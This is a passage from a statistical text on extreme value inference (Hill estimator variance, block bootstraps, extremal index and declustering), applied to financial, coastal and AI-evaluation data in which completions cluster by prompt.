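### Reading the variance off the Hill plot

One could cut a time series into long blocks, compute a Hill estimate in each, and see how much the estimates vary. Drees considers this cumbersome, because the analyst must choose a block length and then a number of extremes that suits every block. Drees instead uses the whole sample and examines how the estimate fluctuates as $k$ changes.

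Write $\hat\gamma_i$ for the Hill estimate from the $i$ largest observations. Its variance is about $\sigma^2/i$, with the same $\sigma^2$ for every $i$. Estimates from few observations therefore scatter widely around $\gamma$, and the amount of scatter reveals $\sigma^2$. The true $\gamma$ is unknown, but $\hat\gamma_k$ is much less noisy than most of the estimates before it and can take its place. The squared differences from $i = j$ to $i = k$ then add up to about $\sigma^2(1/j + \dots + 1/k)$, which is close to $\sigma^2\log(k/j)$. This suggests the estimator

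$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\log(k/j)} \sum_{i=j}^{k} (\hat\gamma_i - \hat\gamma_k)^2.$$

A single sample can give the variance of an estimate, even though the $\hat\gamma_i$ share most of their data, because the tail covariance function $c$ is homogeneous. This makes the scaled error $\sqrt{i}\,(\hat\gamma_i - \gamma)$, plotted against $\log i$, behave like a stationary series. It varies between $i = 5$ and $i = 10$ in the same way as between 200 and 400, so averaging its square over a long stretch of $\log i$ gives its variance. Drees proved that the estimator converges to $\sigma^2$ if $j/k$ tends to zero slowly enough, and found that very small values of $j$ often work in practice.

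The estimate $\hat\sigma^2$ is imprecise because $\log(k/j)$ is never large. For $k = 500$ and $j = 2$ it is 5.5, so the plot contains only a few nearly independent stretches. For independent data from an exact power law, the standard deviation of $\hat\sigma^2$ is then about three-quarters of its mean, by a normal approximation. With $k = 500{,}000$ it would still be more than half the mean.

The estimator is also somewhat too small on average, because $\hat\gamma_k$ shares data with the estimates we compare it with. In the same example, the squared differences add up to $4.8\sigma^2$ on average, not $5.5\sigma^2$. The exact divisor depends on the unknown covariance between $\hat\gamma_i$ and $\hat\gamma_k$. But a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the expected squared difference is at least $\sigma^2(i^{-1/2} - k^{-1/2})^2$. Dividing the sum of the squared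 differences by the sum of the factors $(i^{-1/2} - k^{-1/2})^2$ gives a conservative estimate of $\sigma^2$, which tends to be too large.

Drees applied this idea to extreme quantiles, which are usually what people want to know. Let $x_p$ be the level that an observation exceeds with probability $p$. The usual estimate extrapolates from the threshold,

$$\hat x_p = X_{(k+1)} \left(\frac{k}{Np}\right)^{\hat\gamma},$$

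so the error of $\log \hat x_p$ is essentially the error of $\hat\gamma$ multiplied by $\log(k/(Np))$. If $\hat x_p^{(i)}$ is the same estimate with $i$ in place of $k$, the cautious estimator is

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{\displaystyle\sum_{i=j}^{k}\left[\frac{\log\big(\hat x_p^{(i)}/\hat x_p^{(k)}\big)}{\log(i/(Np))}\right]^2}{\displaystyle\sum_{i=j}^{k}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt i} - \frac{\log(k/(Np))}{\log(i/(Np))}\,\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\right]^2}.$$

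The 95% interval for $x_p$ runs from $\hat x_p$ divided by $\exp\!\big(1.96\,\hat\sigma \log(k/(Np))/\sqrt{k}\big)$ to $\hat x_p$ multiplied by it.

### The Nasdaq returns

Drees tried the method on the Nasdaq Composite stock index, using 1,007 daily log returns from 1997 to 2000. Drees wanted to estimate the 0.999 quantile, a daily rise so large that we would expect about one in the whole period. Such a rise is a risk for investors who bet on a fall. Drees did not study the large falls because, surprisingly, there was hardly any evidence of a power-law tail in them.

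The Hill estimate for the raw returns climbed steadily once $k$ passed 100, a sign of bias. Drees therefore subtracted the smallest return from all the returns, which made every value non-negative. The estimate then stayed almost flat, at about 0.10, from $k = 100$ to $k = 400$. A shift does not change the true extreme value index, but it can change how soon the power law becomes accurate. This matters to evaluators because the Hill estimate depends on the zero point of the risk score, which is often arbitrary.

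With $k = 400$, and after undoing the shift, the estimated quantile was 0.096, a rise of about 10% in a day. The 99% interval that allows for dependence ran from 0.075 to 0.119. Drees only plotted the interval for independent data, but the formula, with $\hat\gamma = 0.10$ and a shift of about 0.10, gives about 0.081 to 0.112. Allowing for dependence therefore widens the interval from about 0.03 to 0.044, a factor of nearly one and a half, which corresponds to a variance about twice as large.

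Clustering may not explain all of this. Even for independent power-law data with these values of $N$, $k$ and $p$, and with $j = 2$ as in the study, the divisor should be about 5 but the cautious divisor is about 1.2, so the estimated variance would be about four times too large on average. The Nasdaq comparison shows how much the choice of method matters, but it is weak evidence that the returns cluster at this threshold. Drees also noted that intervals assuming independence are not necessarily too short for financial returns, since dependence may be negligible among the largest values, but that using them there has very little theoretical justification.

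Simulations are a better test, because the true quantile is known. Drees generated 10,000 series of 2,000 values from each of seven models. Four were ARMA models with $\gamma = 1/3$, in which each value is $\varphi$ times the previous value, plus fresh noise, plus $\vartheta$ times the previous noise. Two were volatility models from finance, and one had independent values. The conventional interval had a nominal miss rate of 5%, but it missed the true quantile more than 13% of the time, and typically more than 20%, in every dependent model except the one closest to independence.

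The next table gives the coverage of Drees's interval when a simple rule picks $k$. The rule uses at least 80 extremes and takes the $k$ with the smallest estimated variance, ignoring variances below the value for independent data.

| Model | Coverage for $p = 1/2{,}000$ | Coverage for $p = 1/10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| ARMA, $\varphi = 0.95$, $\vartheta = 0.9$ | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| ARMA, $\varphi = 0.95$, $\vartheta = -0.6$ | 94.7% | 93.4% |
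| ARMA, $\varphi = 0.95$, $\vartheta = -0.9$ | 93.9% | 93.3% |
| ARMA, $\varphi = 0.3$, $\vartheta = 0.9$ | 89.9% | 85.9% |
| ARCH | 92.3% | 91.4% |
| GARCH | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Independent | 94.6% | 94.0% |

Most of these are close to 95%. Surprisingly, coverage is highest in the first model, where dependence is strongest and $V$ is about 14, and lowest in the fourth, where $V$ is only about 1.8. Drees attributes the high coverage to bias. In the first model the power law fits poorly once $k$ exceeds 200, so the estimates drift as $k$ grows, and this drift inflates the variance estimate. The interval widens and happens to cover the true value. This widening is a useful safeguard, but good coverage therefore does not prove that the method measured the dependence correctly.

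The method was less reliable further out in the tail. Coverage fell considerably, especially in the volatility models, when Drees fixed $k$ and estimated the variance from estimates of the 1-in-10,000 level, which lies well beyond the largest value in a typical series of 2,000. Using the 1-in-2,000 level instead largely solved the problem.

### The multiplier block bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates a statistic's error by randomly perturbing the data many times and recomputing the statistic each time. With dependent data, the perturbation must keep clusters intact, so one perturbs whole blocks of consecutive observations. Jentsch and Kulik (2021), in *Bootstrapping Hill estimator and tail array sums for regularly varying time series*, found that the obvious way of doing this for the Hill estimator misestimates the error.

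Cut the series into blocks. In block $b$, let $N_b$ be the number of exceedances and $S_b$ the sum of their log ratios. The Hill estimate is

$$\hat\gamma = \frac{\sum_b S_b}{\sum_b N_b} = \frac{\sum_b S_b}{k}.$$

Now draw for each block an independent random number $\xi_b$ with mean 0 and variance 1, and give the block the weight $1 + \xi_b$. The naive bootstrap applies the weights to the numerator and keeps $k$ in the denominator. Its deviation from the estimate is

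$$\hat\gamma^{*} - \hat\gamma = \frac{1}{k}\sum_b \xi_b S_b, \qquad \text{with variance} \qquad \frac{1}{k^2}\sum_b S_b^2$$

over repeated draws of the $\xi_b$.

If the data are independent and each block is a single observation, the sum has $k$ nonzero terms, each the square of one log ratio. A log ratio is exponential with mean $\gamma$, so its mean square is its variance $\gamma^2$ plus its squared mean $\gamma^2$, or $2\gamma^2$. The naive variance is therefore about $2\gamma^2/k$, twice the correct value.

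The excess arises because changing the weights gives the perturbed sample, in effect, more or fewer than $k$ exceedances, whereas the numerator of the Hill estimator always has exactly $k$ terms. The naive bootstrap therefore reproduces the error of a different estimator, which divides the sum of log ratios by the expected number of exceedances. That estimator can't be used because the expected number is unknown. Its variance is $2\gamma^2/k$ because an unusually large number of exceedances inflates the numerator without changing the denominator.

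Jentsch and Kulik's remedy is to let $k$ vary as well, by putting the same weights in the denominator:

$$\hat\gamma^{**} = \frac{\sum_b (1+\xi_b)\,S_b}{\sum_b (1+\xi_b)\,N_b}.$$

Subtract $\hat\gamma$ and use the fact that $\sum_b (S_b - \hat\gamma N_b) = 0$. To first order, this leaves

$$\hat\gamma^{**} - \hat\gamma \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_b \xi_b\,(S_b - \hat\gamma N_b), \qquad \text{with variance} \qquad \frac{1}{k^2}\sum_b (S_b - \hat\gamma N_b)^2.$$

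For independent data, each nonzero term is now the squared deviation of one log ratio from its mean. These terms average $\gamma^2$, so the variance is $\gamma^2/k$. A heavily weighted exceedance adds to both the numerator and the denominator, so it changes the estimate only if its log ratio differs from the average.

The naive version does at least as badly with clusters. In the notation of the last section, two exceedances have log ratios $M + D_1$ and $M + D_2$, and their expected product is $2\gamma^2$ plus $\gamma$ times the expected distance between them. The pair should contribute only $\gamma^2$, so the naive variance is at least twice the correct value.

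The repaired bootstrap takes little computation because it sorts the data only once, whereas an ordinary block bootstrap sorts every new sample it draws. The user must still choose a block length, and Jentsch and Kulik do not settle how to choose it. In their simulations, blocks that were too short missed part of the dependence, and blocks that were too long left too few blocks to vary.

They simulated 1,000 series of 500 or 1,000 values from each of four models, with $k$ up to a tenth of the sample. For independent power-law data, the naive intervals covered the true $\gamma$ more than 95% of the time at all but the smallest $k$, as the theory predicts. The repaired intervals covered it slightly less than 95% of the time, and their coverage improved as $k$ grew. Ordinary bootstrap intervals were systematically too short. For independent data from a Student distribution, the repaired intervals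 came close to 95% coverage only for some values of $k$, because bias dominated at larger values.

The pattern was much the same for an autoregression with $\varphi = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.25$, for which $V$ is 2.39, and for an ARCH model. In these cases the blocks had 20 or 30 values, so each series contained only 25 to 33 blocks. This is encouraging for samples of modest size, but the clusters were small. Their mean size in the autoregression was 1.69, so 50 exceedances form about 30 clusters, compared with 20 in the running example.

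### A formula for prompts

In an evaluation the blocks are known, because every completion belongs to a prompt. This makes it possible to write the variance down directly, without random weights. For prompt $i$, let $N_i$ be the number of exceedances and $S_i$ the sum of their log ratios. The error of the estimate is

$$\hat\gamma - \gamma = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (S_i - \gamma N_i).$$

The expected value of $S_i$ is $\gamma$ times the expected value of $N_i$, so each term has mean zero and its variance is its mean square. The prompts are independent, so the variances add up. We do not know the mean squares, but we observe one value of each term and can use its square, with $\hat\gamma$ in place of $\gamma$. The estimated variance of $\hat\gamma$ is then

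$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat\gamma) = \frac{1}{k^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Bigg[\sum_{j:\,X_{ij} > u} \left(\log\frac{X_{ij}}{u} - \hat\gamma\right)\Bigg]^2,$$

where $X_{ij}$ is the risk score of completion $j$ of prompt $i$. This is also the variance of the repaired bootstrap with one prompt per block. The derivation treats $k$ as random and $u$ as fixed, but the Hill estimator has the same limiting variance when $k$ is fixed and $u$ is the next largest score.

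The formula needs no block length. Multiplying out the square gives a sum that includes every pair of exceedances from the same prompt with weight 1 and no pairs from different prompts. In a time series, the analyst does not know which pairs belong together, so Hill (the econometrician) uses weights that shrink with the distance between two observations, at a rate the analyst must choose.

Hill's formula, as printed in the revised version of March 2006, has a flaw that is easy to copy. It subtracts $(k/N)\hat\gamma$ from every observation, extreme or not, instead of subtracting $\hat\gamma$ from the log ratio of each exceedance. For independent data, the result tends to $2\gamma^2$ instead of $\gamma^2$, for the same reason as in the naive bootstrap. A version adapted to prompts should subtract $\hat\gamma$ at the exceedances and nothing elsewhere.

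In the running example, ten large prompts have 45 exceedances each and ten small prompts have 5 each. Suppose the log ratios average 0.7 on five of the large prompts, 0.3 on the other five, and 0.5 on each small prompt, so the overall average is 0.5. Each large prompt then has an inner sum of $45 \times 0.2 = 9$ or $-9$, and each small prompt has an inner sum of zero. The variance is $10 \times 81/500^2 = 0.00324$, which gives a standard error of 0.057 and a 95% interval from 0.39 to 0.61.

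This standard error lies between the naive 0.022 and the 0.143 that we obtained from the cluster sizes. The naive figure is right if a prompt affects only how often its completions exceed $u$. The larger figure is right if a prompt's log ratios are as strongly correlated as the cluster sizes suggest. The formula for prompts needs neither assumption, because it uses the observed log ratios.

### What counts as a cluster

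The derivation assumed the prompts are independent, but evaluators often write one request in several wordings or put many requests into the same template, such as a role-play meant to get past a model's refusals. If the template makes high scores more extreme, the inner sums of its prompts will tend to have the same sign. The formula leaves out the products of different prompts' inner sums, so it will then underestimate the variance.

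The remedy is to sum the deviations within each family of related prompts before squaring. In the example, suppose the five prompts with an average of 0.7 share one template and the five with an average of 0.3 share another. The two families have sums of 45 and $-45$, so the variance is $2 \times 45^2/500^2 = 0.0162$, and the standard error for the same scores rises from 0.057 to 0.127.

Sometimes the groups overlap, as when an evaluator puts each of 20 requests into each of 10 templates. Two prompts are then related if they share a request or a template. One can compute the variance with requests as clusters, add the variance with templates as clusters, and subtract the variance with single prompts as clusters, because each of the first two includes it. With few groups the result can be negative, a sign that the data are insufficient for this calculation.

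The right grouping depends on the conclusion the evaluator wants to draw. If future users will use templates the evaluator has never seen, the sampled templates are a few draws from a larger population, and the template is the cluster. If the conclusion concerns only these ten templates, filled with new requests, then differences between the templates are part of what the evaluator wants to measure, not a source of error, and the request is the cluster.

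The same reasoning applies when the conclusion concerns only the prompts in hand. Completions are then independent but have different distributions. Einmahl and He analyse this case in *Extreme Value Inference for Heterogeneous Power Law Data*. The Hill estimator then estimates the index of the average distribution, and its variance can be substantially smaller than for identically distributed data. A prompt whose completions exceed $u$ 90% of the time will have close to 45 exceedances in every run of 50, so its share of the extremes hardly varies. The formula that treats prompts as clusters therefore overstates the variance for conclusions about these prompts alone.

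When in doubt, the larger grouping is safer because it allows for dependence at every level below it, but it leaves fewer clusters. In the template example, just two families determine the standard error of 0.127, and a variance estimated from two numbers is too unreliable to trust.

### Ten or twenty clusters

All these corrections rely on many independent clusters. In the running example, ten prompts supply 90% of the exceedances, and exceedances in real evaluations may be just as concentrated. The harmful output that Angell and colleagues drew from Olmo-3-7B came from only about 56 prompts, and a threshold that only the worst output exceeds would leave even fewer.

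The normal approximation fails first. Leadbetter, Rootzén and de Haan show that tail array sums become normal if the expected number of exceedances grows without limit. If that number stays bounded, the sums have a compound Poisson distribution, meaning that each adds up a random number of random cluster contributions. A tail from ten clusters is closer to the second case, even if it contains 500 exceedances.

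Suppose ten equal clusters supply the whole tail and all exceedances in a cluster have the same log ratio. The Hill estimate is then the average of ten independent exponential variables. Even if the analyst knows the correct $V$, the interval $\hat\gamma \pm 1.96\,\hat\gamma/\sqrt{10}$ contains the true $\gamma$ about 90% of the time, and in nearly all the misses the true tail is heavier than the interval allows. With twenty clusters, the coverage is about 93%.

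Solving the limit for $\gamma$ gives an interval that fixes this particular failure. Here it runs from $\hat\gamma/(1 + 1.96/\sqrt{10})$ to $\hat\gamma/(1 - 1.96/\sqrt{10})$ and has a coverage of about 95%. In the running example, it runs from 0.32 to 1.14. An evaluator who worries about heavy tails should prefer this interval.

In practice $V$ is unknown, and the analyst must estimate the variance from the same ten clusters. With ten exponential contributions, the standard deviation of the estimated variance is about 90% of its mean. If no cluster in the sample has a very large log ratio, the estimate of $\gamma$ is too low, and because the contributions look alike, the estimated variance is too low as well. The correlation between the estimate of $\gamma$ and the estimated variance is about 0.7. The samples with the lowest estimates of $\gamma$ therefore tend to have the narrowest intervals,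 and coverage drops below 90%.

Survey statisticians who have few clusters often multiply the variance by $G/(G-1)$, where $G$ is the number of clusters, and replace 1.96 with the corresponding value from a Student distribution. With ten clusters, these changes widen the interval by 22%. This correction would be right if the clusters were equal in size and their contributions normally distributed, but it does not remove the skewness.

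The bootstrap does not help either. As Drees observes, most blocks of a series contain no extremes, so giving those blocks random weights changes nothing. A thousand bootstrap draws from the running example only reweight the same twenty prompts, and they cannot show what an eleventh large prompt would have looked like. Drees's method of varying $k$ has the same limitation, since the estimates for smaller $k$ come from the same prompts or fewer.

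The analyst can lower the threshold so that more prompts supply exceedances, though this increases bias, or collect more prompts. If neither is possible, it helps to report, next to the standard error, how many prompts supply the exceedances and how many supply most of them. A reader who knows that ten prompts account for 450 of 500 exceedances will be cautious about an interval of 0.39 to 0.61.

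## Second view: keep one score per cluster

In the running example, an analyst can take the highest score from each of the 20 prompts with an exceedance, drop the other 480 exceedances, and treat the 20 maxima as an ordinary independent sample. Statisticians call this declustering. It is simpler than correcting the pooled estimate, which involves keeping all 500 exceedances and then discounting them heavily, using a variance estimated from only ten or twenty prompts.

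### The case for cluster maxima

Coastal engineers and hydrologists often keep one value per cluster, following Davison and Smith's *Models for exceedances over high thresholds* (1990). In the standard example, given in TU Delft's course text *Peak Over Threshold (POT)*, a single storm causes five hourly wave heights in a row to exceed 2.5 metres. Drees cites a study in which de Haan and de Ronde used wave heights, wave periods and water levels recorded every three hours near the Dutch coast. They kept only the highest value of each quantity in each storm, which left them with nearly independent data.

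Independence would be of little use if the maxima had a different tail from the scores. To see that they have the same tail index, write $\theta(x)$ for the extremal index at level $x$. By its definition for prompts,

$$P(\text{prompt maximum} > x) = m\,\theta(x)\,P(\text{score} > x).$$

Dividing this by the same equation at the threshold $u$ gives

$$P(\text{prompt maximum} > x \mid \text{prompt maximum} > u) \approx \frac{\theta(x)}{\theta(u)}\left(\frac{x}{u}\right)^{-\alpha}.$$

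If $\theta(x)$ stays at its limit for all $x \ge u$, the first factor is 1, and the maxima follow the same power law as the scores. A prompt maximum is $m\theta$ times as likely as a single score to exceed a high level, and this constant factor doesn't change the exponent.

The standard formulas then apply. If $C$ clusters have an exceedance, the Hill estimate from their maxima has variance $\gamma^2/C$, with no inflation factor to estimate. The analyst can also avoid using the normal approximation on so few observations, because the sum of $C$ independent exponential variables with the same mean has a gamma distribution. If the log ratios of the 20 maxima average 0.5, the exact 95% interval for $\gamma$ is 0.34 to 0.82.

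### Finding clusters in a series

In a time series, nothing marks where one cluster ends and the next begins, so the analyst needs a rule to separate them. Dividing the resulting number of clusters by the number of exceedances also gives an estimate of $\theta$. For example, a series of 100 hourly values might exceed the threshold at hours 10, 11, 14, 30, 31 and 90.

The blocks method cuts the series into blocks of length $r$ and counts each block with an exceedance as one cluster. Blocks of 20 hours give three clusters, so the estimate of $\theta$ is 3/6, or 0.5. With blocks of 30 hours, the boundary between hours 30 and 31 splits what looks like a single event.

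The runs method ends a cluster once $\kappa$ consecutive values have stayed below $u$. With $J$ exceedances, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{J}\sum_t \mathbf{1}\{X_t > u,\ X_{t+1} \le u,\ \dots,\ X_{t+\kappa} \le u\}.$$

In the example, a run length of 2 gives four clusters, 5 gives three, and 20 gives two, so the estimate falls from 0.67 to 0.33. *Statistical Inference for Extremes of Stationary Processes* explains that the run length should match the lag at which extremes become independent, but an analyst rarely knows that lag.

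Ferro and Segers (2003), in *Inference for clusters of extreme values*, removed this choice by estimating $\theta$ before they identify any clusters. They look at the times $T_1, \dots, T_{J-1}$ between successive exceedances. Measured in units of the average gap, a gap is close to zero with probability $1-\theta$, when the next exceedance belongs to the same cluster. Otherwise it is the wait for a new cluster, which is exponential with mean $1/\theta$. The mean gap is therefore $\theta \cdot 1/\theta = 1$ and the mean squared gap is $\theta \cdot 2/\theta^2 = 2/\theta$, so $\theta$ is twice the squared mean divided by the mean square. With a small correction, because observed gaps cannot be shorter than one step, the intervals estimator is

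$$\hat\theta = \frac{2\left(\sum_i (T_i - 1)\right)^2}{(J-1)\sum_i (T_i-1)(T_i-2)},$$

capped at 1. This form applies when at least one gap is longer than two steps. In the example the gaps are 1, 3, 16, 1 and 59, and the estimate is 0.64, though five gaps are far too few for a serious one. About that share of the gaps should separate clusters, so the three longest gaps become the boundaries, which gives four clusters. The only remaining choice is the threshold.

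Robert, Segers and Ferro (2008), in *A Sliding Blocks Estimator for the Extremal Index*, kept the blocks but used them better. Two clusters sometimes fall into one block, and a simple count misses one of them. If clusters arrive at random, the share of blocks without any exceedance is about $e^{-a}$, where $a$ is the average number of clusters per block. This suggests the estimator

$$\hat\theta = \frac{-\log(\text{share of blocks without an exceedance})}{\text{average number of exceedances per block}}.$$

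They then replaced the separate blocks with a window of length $r$ that slides along the series one step at a time. The result no longer depends on where the first block starts, although the overlapping windows contain no new data. The analyst must still choose $u$ and $r$.

Robert and colleagues proved that sliding the blocks never increases the variance in the limit. With one cluster per block on average and clusters of equal size, it reduces the variance by about 40%. In simulations of 10,000 series, each with 10,000 values, sliding blocks always gave the smaller standard error. But both versions tended to overestimate $\theta$, and with short blocks their confidence intervals often missed the true value. For daily losses on the FTSE 100 share index from 1968 to 2001, the sliding estimate settled near 1/3, about half the value an earlier analysis obtained with another method.

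Berghaus and Bücher studied an estimator, proposed by Paul Northrop, that uses a block length $r$ but no threshold. For each block, let $Z$ be $r$ times the fraction of the whole sample that lies above the block's maximum. The definition of the extremal index implies that $Z$ exceeds $\tau$ with probability close to $e^{-\theta\tau}$. So $Z$ is roughly exponential with mean $1/\theta$, and the reciprocal of its average over the blocks estimates $\theta$. The blocks can again be separate or sliding.

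They compared six estimators in 17 settings, each at its best block length or threshold, and found that none was best overall. Two of the six came first six times each, and the intervals estimator came first once. Coverage depended heavily on block length. In one model with $\theta = 0.25$, the nominal 95% interval from sliding blocks contained the true value 1% of the time with blocks of 32 values, 71% with blocks of 64 and 92% with blocks of 128. Bücher and Jennessen (2019), in *Method of moments estimators for the extremal index*, replaced the average of $Z$ with other summaries, such as the average of its logarithm, and obtained a smaller variance when $\theta$ is close to 1.

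Fawcett and Walshaw (2015), in *Sea-surge and wind speed extremes*, compared several of these methods on 1,000 simulated series of 10,000 values each, setting the threshold so that 5% of values exceeded it. The table gives the average estimate for three kinds of series: a Markov chain whose neighbouring values tend to be extreme together, a series in which each value is the larger of fresh noise and a fraction of the previous value, and a normally distributed autoregression with coefficient 0.5.

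| Series | True $\theta$ | Runs, $\kappa = 10$ | Runs, $\kappa = 30$ | Intervals | Northrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | 0.328 | 0.280 | 0.197 | 0.340 | 0.353 |
| Larger of noise and previous value | 0.5 | 0.454 | 0.402 | 0.501 | 0.507 |
| Normal autoregression | 1 | 0.503 | 0.234 | 0.745 | 0.814 |

The runs method does worst because long runs merge separate clusters. In the last row every method gives a value well below 1, but much of this gap is not an error, because the exceedances do cluster at this threshold and the extremal index is about 0.71. It reaches 1 only at far higher thresholds. Fawcett and Walshaw recommend the intervals estimator because it is automatic. Their formula in the appendix of *Sea-surge and wind speed extremes* lacks the factor 2 and has the square inside the sum. As printed, it gives values near zero for any long series.

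### Prompts as ready-made clusters

An evaluator needs none of these rules, because each completion is labeled with its prompt. In the running example, the estimate of $\theta$ is the 0.04 found earlier. The logarithmic formula would give $-\log(0.9)/2.5 = 0.042$, since it allows for two clusters in the same block. That correction is unnecessary here, because the prompt defines the cluster. A family of related prompts counts as one cluster, so we keep only its maximum.

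The evaluator still has to choose the threshold and the number of completions per prompt. The highest of 50 scores tends to be larger than the highest of 10, so every prompt should have the same number of completions. Otherwise the maxima come from different distributions, and a prompt may stand out only because the evaluator sampled it more often.

Maxima also measure how bad the worst of $m$ completions is, which differs slightly from how bad a single completion is. Dividing the probability that a prompt's maximum exceeds a high level by $m\theta$ gives the probability that a single completion exceeds it. In the example, $m\theta = 50 \times 0.04 = 2$, so the level that one completion in a million exceeds is the level that two prompt maxima in a million exceed, provided $\theta$ stays at 0.04 that far into the tail.

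### Fewer scores, smaller error

It may seem that discarding 480 of 500 exceedances must make the estimate less precise. In the limit where cluster maxima are exactly Pareto, meaning that they follow an exact power law above $u$, the opposite is true. With $k$ exceedances there are $C = k/E[K]$ clusters, so the two variances at a common threshold are

$$\text{maxima: } \frac{\gamma^2}{k}\,E[K], \qquad \text{pooled: } \frac{\gamma^2}{k}\,\frac{E[K^2]}{E[K]}.$$

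Their ratio is

$$\frac{\text{pooled variance}}{\text{variance from maxima}} = \frac{E[K^2]}{(E[K])^2} = 1 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(K)}{(E[K])^2},$$

which is never below 1. The last term is the squared coefficient of variation of the cluster size. Robert and colleagues show how to estimate it from the variance of the number of exceedances in a sliding window, so an analyst can estimate the ratio for a time series without identifying the clusters.

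In the running example, half the clusters have size 45 and half have size 5. The mean size is 25 and the variance is 400, so the ratio is $1 + 400/625 = 1.64$. The standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{20} = 0.112$ from the maxima and 0.143 from the pooled scores. The ratio also happens to be 1.64 for the autoregression with $\varphi = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. If all clusters have the same size, the two methods are equally precise.

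The estimate from cluster maxima does better because it gives every cluster the same weight. The pooled estimate weights clusters by their size, so a few large ones dominate it. In the autoregression, discarding the other values loses no information because the largest value determines the rest of the cluster.

### Maxima that are not yet Pareto

The comparison assumes that $\theta(x)$ has settled by the threshold in use. When it has not, the maxima can give a badly wrong answer. Take the case in which a prompt affects only how often its completions exceed $u$, not how far. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the log ratios are independent exponential variables with mean 0.5, and the largest of $N$ of them has mean

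$$0.5\left(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1N\right).$$

This is 2.20 for a prompt with 45 exceedances and 1.14 for a prompt with 5. The 20 maxima in the running example would average 1.67, more than three times the true $\gamma$, whereas the pooled estimate would be right on average. The usual interval around the average of the maxima, 1.67 plus or minus 0.73, would lie entirely above the true value.

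In principle, a higher threshold solves the problem, because the maxima become Pareto once even the large prompts rarely have more than one exceedance. But if each large prompt has only a 10% chance of an exceedance, the ten large prompts together yield one maximum above the threshold on average, and the small prompts add almost nothing. Comparing the two methods at a common threshold therefore favors the maxima, which may need a much higher threshold than the pooled scores.

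A simple check is to compute both estimates at the same $u$. In the limit they agree apart from sampling error, so a much larger estimate from the maxima suggests that the maxima are not yet Pareto. The better method then depends on whether the prompt or the individual draw makes a score extreme.

### Fawcett and Walshaw's simulations

Lee Fawcett and David Walshaw, who study extreme winds and sea levels, have made the most sustained criticism of declustering. In simulations for their 2007 paper, *Improved estimation for temporally clustered extremes*, they found that fitting only the cluster peaks can seriously bias both the estimated parameters and the levels that engineers design for. The bias appeared with every declustering scheme they considered and across the whole range of tail behaviour. It became negligible when they analysed all exceedances and widened the standard errors to allow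 for dependence.

Fawcett and Walshaw (2012), in *Estimating return levels from serially dependent extremes*, added that declustering wastes a lot of data. A return level is the height that the sea, for example, exceeds on average once in a given number of years. They estimated return levels from all exceedances and an estimate of $\theta$. When they used the intervals estimator for $\theta$, this could more than double the precision.

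An accurate result requires a good estimate of $\theta$. For a power-law tail, the return level is proportional to $\theta^{\gamma}$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, using the average runs estimate of 0.197 for the Markov chain instead of the true value of 0.328 would lower the return level by 23%.

Their 2015 simulations gave the following errors for the Markov chain, with $\kappa = 10$ for the peaks and the intervals estimator for all exceedances. The root mean squared error (RMSE) combines bias and random scatter.

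| Return period | Bias, peaks | RMSE, peaks | Bias, all exceedances | RMSE, all exceedances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | −0.040 | 0.060 | −0.032 | 0.049 |
| 50 years | −0.054 | 0.072 | −0.031 | 0.061 |
| 1,000 years | −0.078 | 0.079 | −0.041 | 0.070 |

Using all exceedances was modestly better throughout. The squared RMSE is the squared bias plus the variance, so we can separate the two. For the 1,000-year level, the standard deviation was about 0.013 with peaks and 0.057 with all exceedances, so peaks did worse there because of their bias. This is compatible with the limit argument, which compares variances and assumes no bias.

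Part of the bias probably comes from merged clusters. Each series has about 500 exceedances, which should form about 164 clusters, but declustering with a run length of 10 gives only about 140. When two clusters merge, only the larger peak is kept, so small peaks become too rare. Fawcett and Walshaw model the amount by which a peak exceeds the threshold with a generalized Pareto distribution, which has a scale parameter and a shape parameter. For heavy tails, the shape is $\gamma$. A shortage of small peaks tends to raise the estimated scale and lower the estimated shape. For example, the larger of two independent exponential excesses has a true shape of 0, but fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to its mean and variance gives a shape of −0.4. When the estimated shape is too low, the estimates of distant return levels are too low as well.

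The Hill estimator has no scale parameter to absorb the shortage, so the same defect pushes its estimate up, as in the prompt example. We therefore cannot infer the direction of the error in Hill estimates from the simulations. The tabulated series also had a shape of −0.4, so its tail is bounded and the Hill estimator does not apply, though the paper reports similar findings for other shapes.

Their data give good support to the criticism that cluster rules are arbitrary. They used three years of sea surges at Newlyn, in southwest England, with 39 cluster peaks above 0.3 metres. Lengthening the run from 10 to 26 observations raised the upper confidence limit for the 1,000-year surge by about 17 metres. The 95% interval for the 50-year surge was 0.80 to 2.09 metres with peaks and 0.71 to 1.02 metres with all exceedances. This difference overstates the gain from using all exceedances, because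 the first interval came from the likelihood and the second from a bootstrap, which cannot include storms that did not occur in those three years. The standard errors, 0.14 and 0.09, differ less.

When the prompt boundaries are known, no arbitrary rule is needed to separate the clusters, and distinct clusters are not merged. The estimate is still biased if $\theta(x)$ keeps changing above the threshold.

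### A random exceedance from each cluster

Picking one exceedance at random from each cluster, instead of the maximum, avoids selecting the largest of several values. The picks are independent, but they have the wrong distribution. A cluster of 45 exceedances counts nine times as much as a cluster of 5 in the pooled sample, but picking one value from each gives them equal weight. Because large clusters usually contain the higher values, the picks underrepresent those values.

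In the autoregression we can calculate the bias. Let $M$ be the log ratio of the largest value in a cluster, which is exponential with mean $\gamma$. Each later value is lower by $d = \log(1/\varphi)$ on the log scale, so the average log ratio in a cluster of $K$ values is $M - (K-1)d/2$. The expected log ratio of a random pick is therefore

$$\gamma - \frac{d}{2}\,(E[K]-1).$$

For $\varphi = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, $d = 0.223$ and $E[K] = 2.78$, so the estimate is 0.30 instead of 0.5. As $\varphi$ approaches 1, the estimate falls to half the true value. Raising the threshold does not help, since this calculation already describes the limit of high thresholds.

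The same can happen with prompts. Suppose the log ratios average 0.53 on each of the ten large prompts and 0.23 on each of the ten small ones. The pooled estimate is 0.5, but picking one score at random from each prompt gives 0.38 on average, which makes the tail look lighter than it is. Weighting each pick by the size of its cluster would correct the mean. But the pooled estimate is the average of this weighted estimate over all possible picks, so the weighted estimate can only be noisier.

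### One completion per prompt

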